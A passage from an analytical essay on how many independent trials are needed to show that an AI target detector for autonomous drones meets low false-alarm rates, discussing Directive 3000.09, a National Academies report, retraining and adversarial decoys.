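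On the original road, a detector that finds 18 of the 20 military vehicles could raise only two false alarms among the 980 other vehicles, or about 1 in 500, if 90% of its reports are to be right. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 95% of its reports would be right. Rates this low are the relevant standard for a drone that attacks alone among civilian traffic, and testers would need a great many trials to show that a detector meets it.

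### How many trials a claim requires

If a system errs with probability *e* on each trial, it will get through *n* independent trials without an error with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Suppose testers want at most a 5% chance that a system with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 passes by luck. They need

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

If the system makes no errors in about 3,000 trials, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The number of error-free trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the maximum error rate they want to claim. If the system makes even one mistake, they need many more trials to support the same claim.

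| Claimed error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

To test a claim about the rate of false alarms, each trial must show the system a harmless object that it might mistake for a target, such as a tractor or a civilian tanker. A test in which every vehicle is an enemy one measures only how often the system misses targets.

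The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames of one tractor are close to a single trial, because a model that mistakes it for a rocket launcher in one frame will probably do so in the next. If testers film 100 tractors and use 30 similar frames of each, they have about 100 trials, which could at best show an error rate below about 3%.

A test result holds only for the conditions tested. A developer who claims that a drone works in clear air, rain, fog and smoke, by day and by night, over fields, forests and towns, must test 24 combinations. At 3,000 trials each, that is about 72,000 trials. A team flying 20 separate approaches a day would take 150 days to complete one combination. Statistical models can share some information between conditions, but only if performance changes smoothly from one to another. One detector found six times as many people in simulated smoke as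 in simulated dust of similar density, which suggests that performance often doesn't change smoothly.

Developers can run recorded footage through a model much faster than they can fly drones, but it is harder to collect thousands of different scenes in which someone has established what each vehicle was. Simulated images can fill gaps, though models often do worse in real smoke or darkness than in simulated conditions. A sensible programme would use simulation to look for failures and reserve separate real footage to estimate how common they are.

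People have never met the standard of 1 error in 1,000 either. In Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's data, trained observers levelled off at about one error in ten on good images. Supporters of delegation can reasonably ask for a comparison between the model and the people it would replace. But operators vary, and a colleague may catch one operator's mistake, whereas every drone with the same software will probably make the same mistake about the same kind of tractor until somebody updates it. That is a reason to test a model more heavily than any single operator.

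### What testers do now

Directive 3000.09 calls for "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and for "realistic" tests against an enemy who adapts. An official summary by the U.S. Department of Defense also calls for a weapon to demonstrate appropriate reliability "under realistic conditions". The directive assigns one Pentagon office to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it gives no numbers for them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive also lacks specific testing protocols for AI. Leaving numbers out is defensible in a policy that covers everything from ship defences to small drones, but it means outsiders cannot tell what a weapon had to achieve to win approval.

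Public tests fall far short of the numbers above. In the Ukrainian ministry's trial of guided drones, seven companies made at most three attempts each. Even if the drones had been identical and all 21 attempts had succeeded, the trial could only have shown a failure rate below about 13%, and that rate would be for reaching a vehicle, not identifying one. Liezenga and colleagues used 3,316 frames from military sites, which is enough in number for a claim of 1 in 1,000, but many of the frames came from the same recordings, and the detectors made far too many errors to support that claim anyway. Armies may run larger tests in secret, but outsiders can't evaluate them.

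The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which a committee wrote for the US Air Force, found that existing test methods do not carry over directly to AI. The Air Force has about 70 years of experience in testing aircraft, and engineers can often predict how an aircraft will behave between the conditions they test. A neural network's behaviour depends on its training data, is hard to inspect and may change with the next update. The committee also reported that the Air Force had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except possibly in secret programmes, so there was hardly any established practice for such purchases in 2023.

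The committee concluded that the right amount of testing depends on factors such as urgency, the risks and the reliability the user needs, and it gave no general number of tests. It also concluded that users will judge an AI system against the performance they had without it. These conclusions are compatible with the 3,000-trial calculation, which gives the number of trials a claim requires once someone has chosen the error rate. Choosing that rate means judging how many wrong strikes are acceptable, which engineers cannot settle by testing.

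The committee's categories are less helpful when an operator confirms a model's proposals. The committee classed target detection as a single element, which means that a user can only accept or reject its output and testers can examine it in isolation. The experiments on confirmation suggest that this is too simple, because operators made different decisions about the same proposals depending on what they could see and when the advice appeared. Testers would have to test the model, the operator and the degraded link together, and count the wrong targets the operator accepted as well as the wrong boxes the model drew.

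Developers in Ukraine keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its camouflage, and each new version could make errors that the old one did not, however thoroughly the old one was tested. The directive requires a new senior review when an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially, but someone has to decide whether each retraining counts as a substantial change. Automatically testing each version on a fixed set of difficult scenes would catch some of the new errors quickly.

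The calculation also assumes that the vehicles in the test and those the drone will meet are random samples from the same population. An enemy who learns what the model looks for can deliberately create cases it gets wrong, for example by moving ammunition in bakery vans or leaving decoys beside a clinic. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the 2012 directive already listed jamming and decoys among the possible causes of failure. Testers should hire people to invent such tricks, but 3,000 successes against known decoys give no statistical assurance about a new one.
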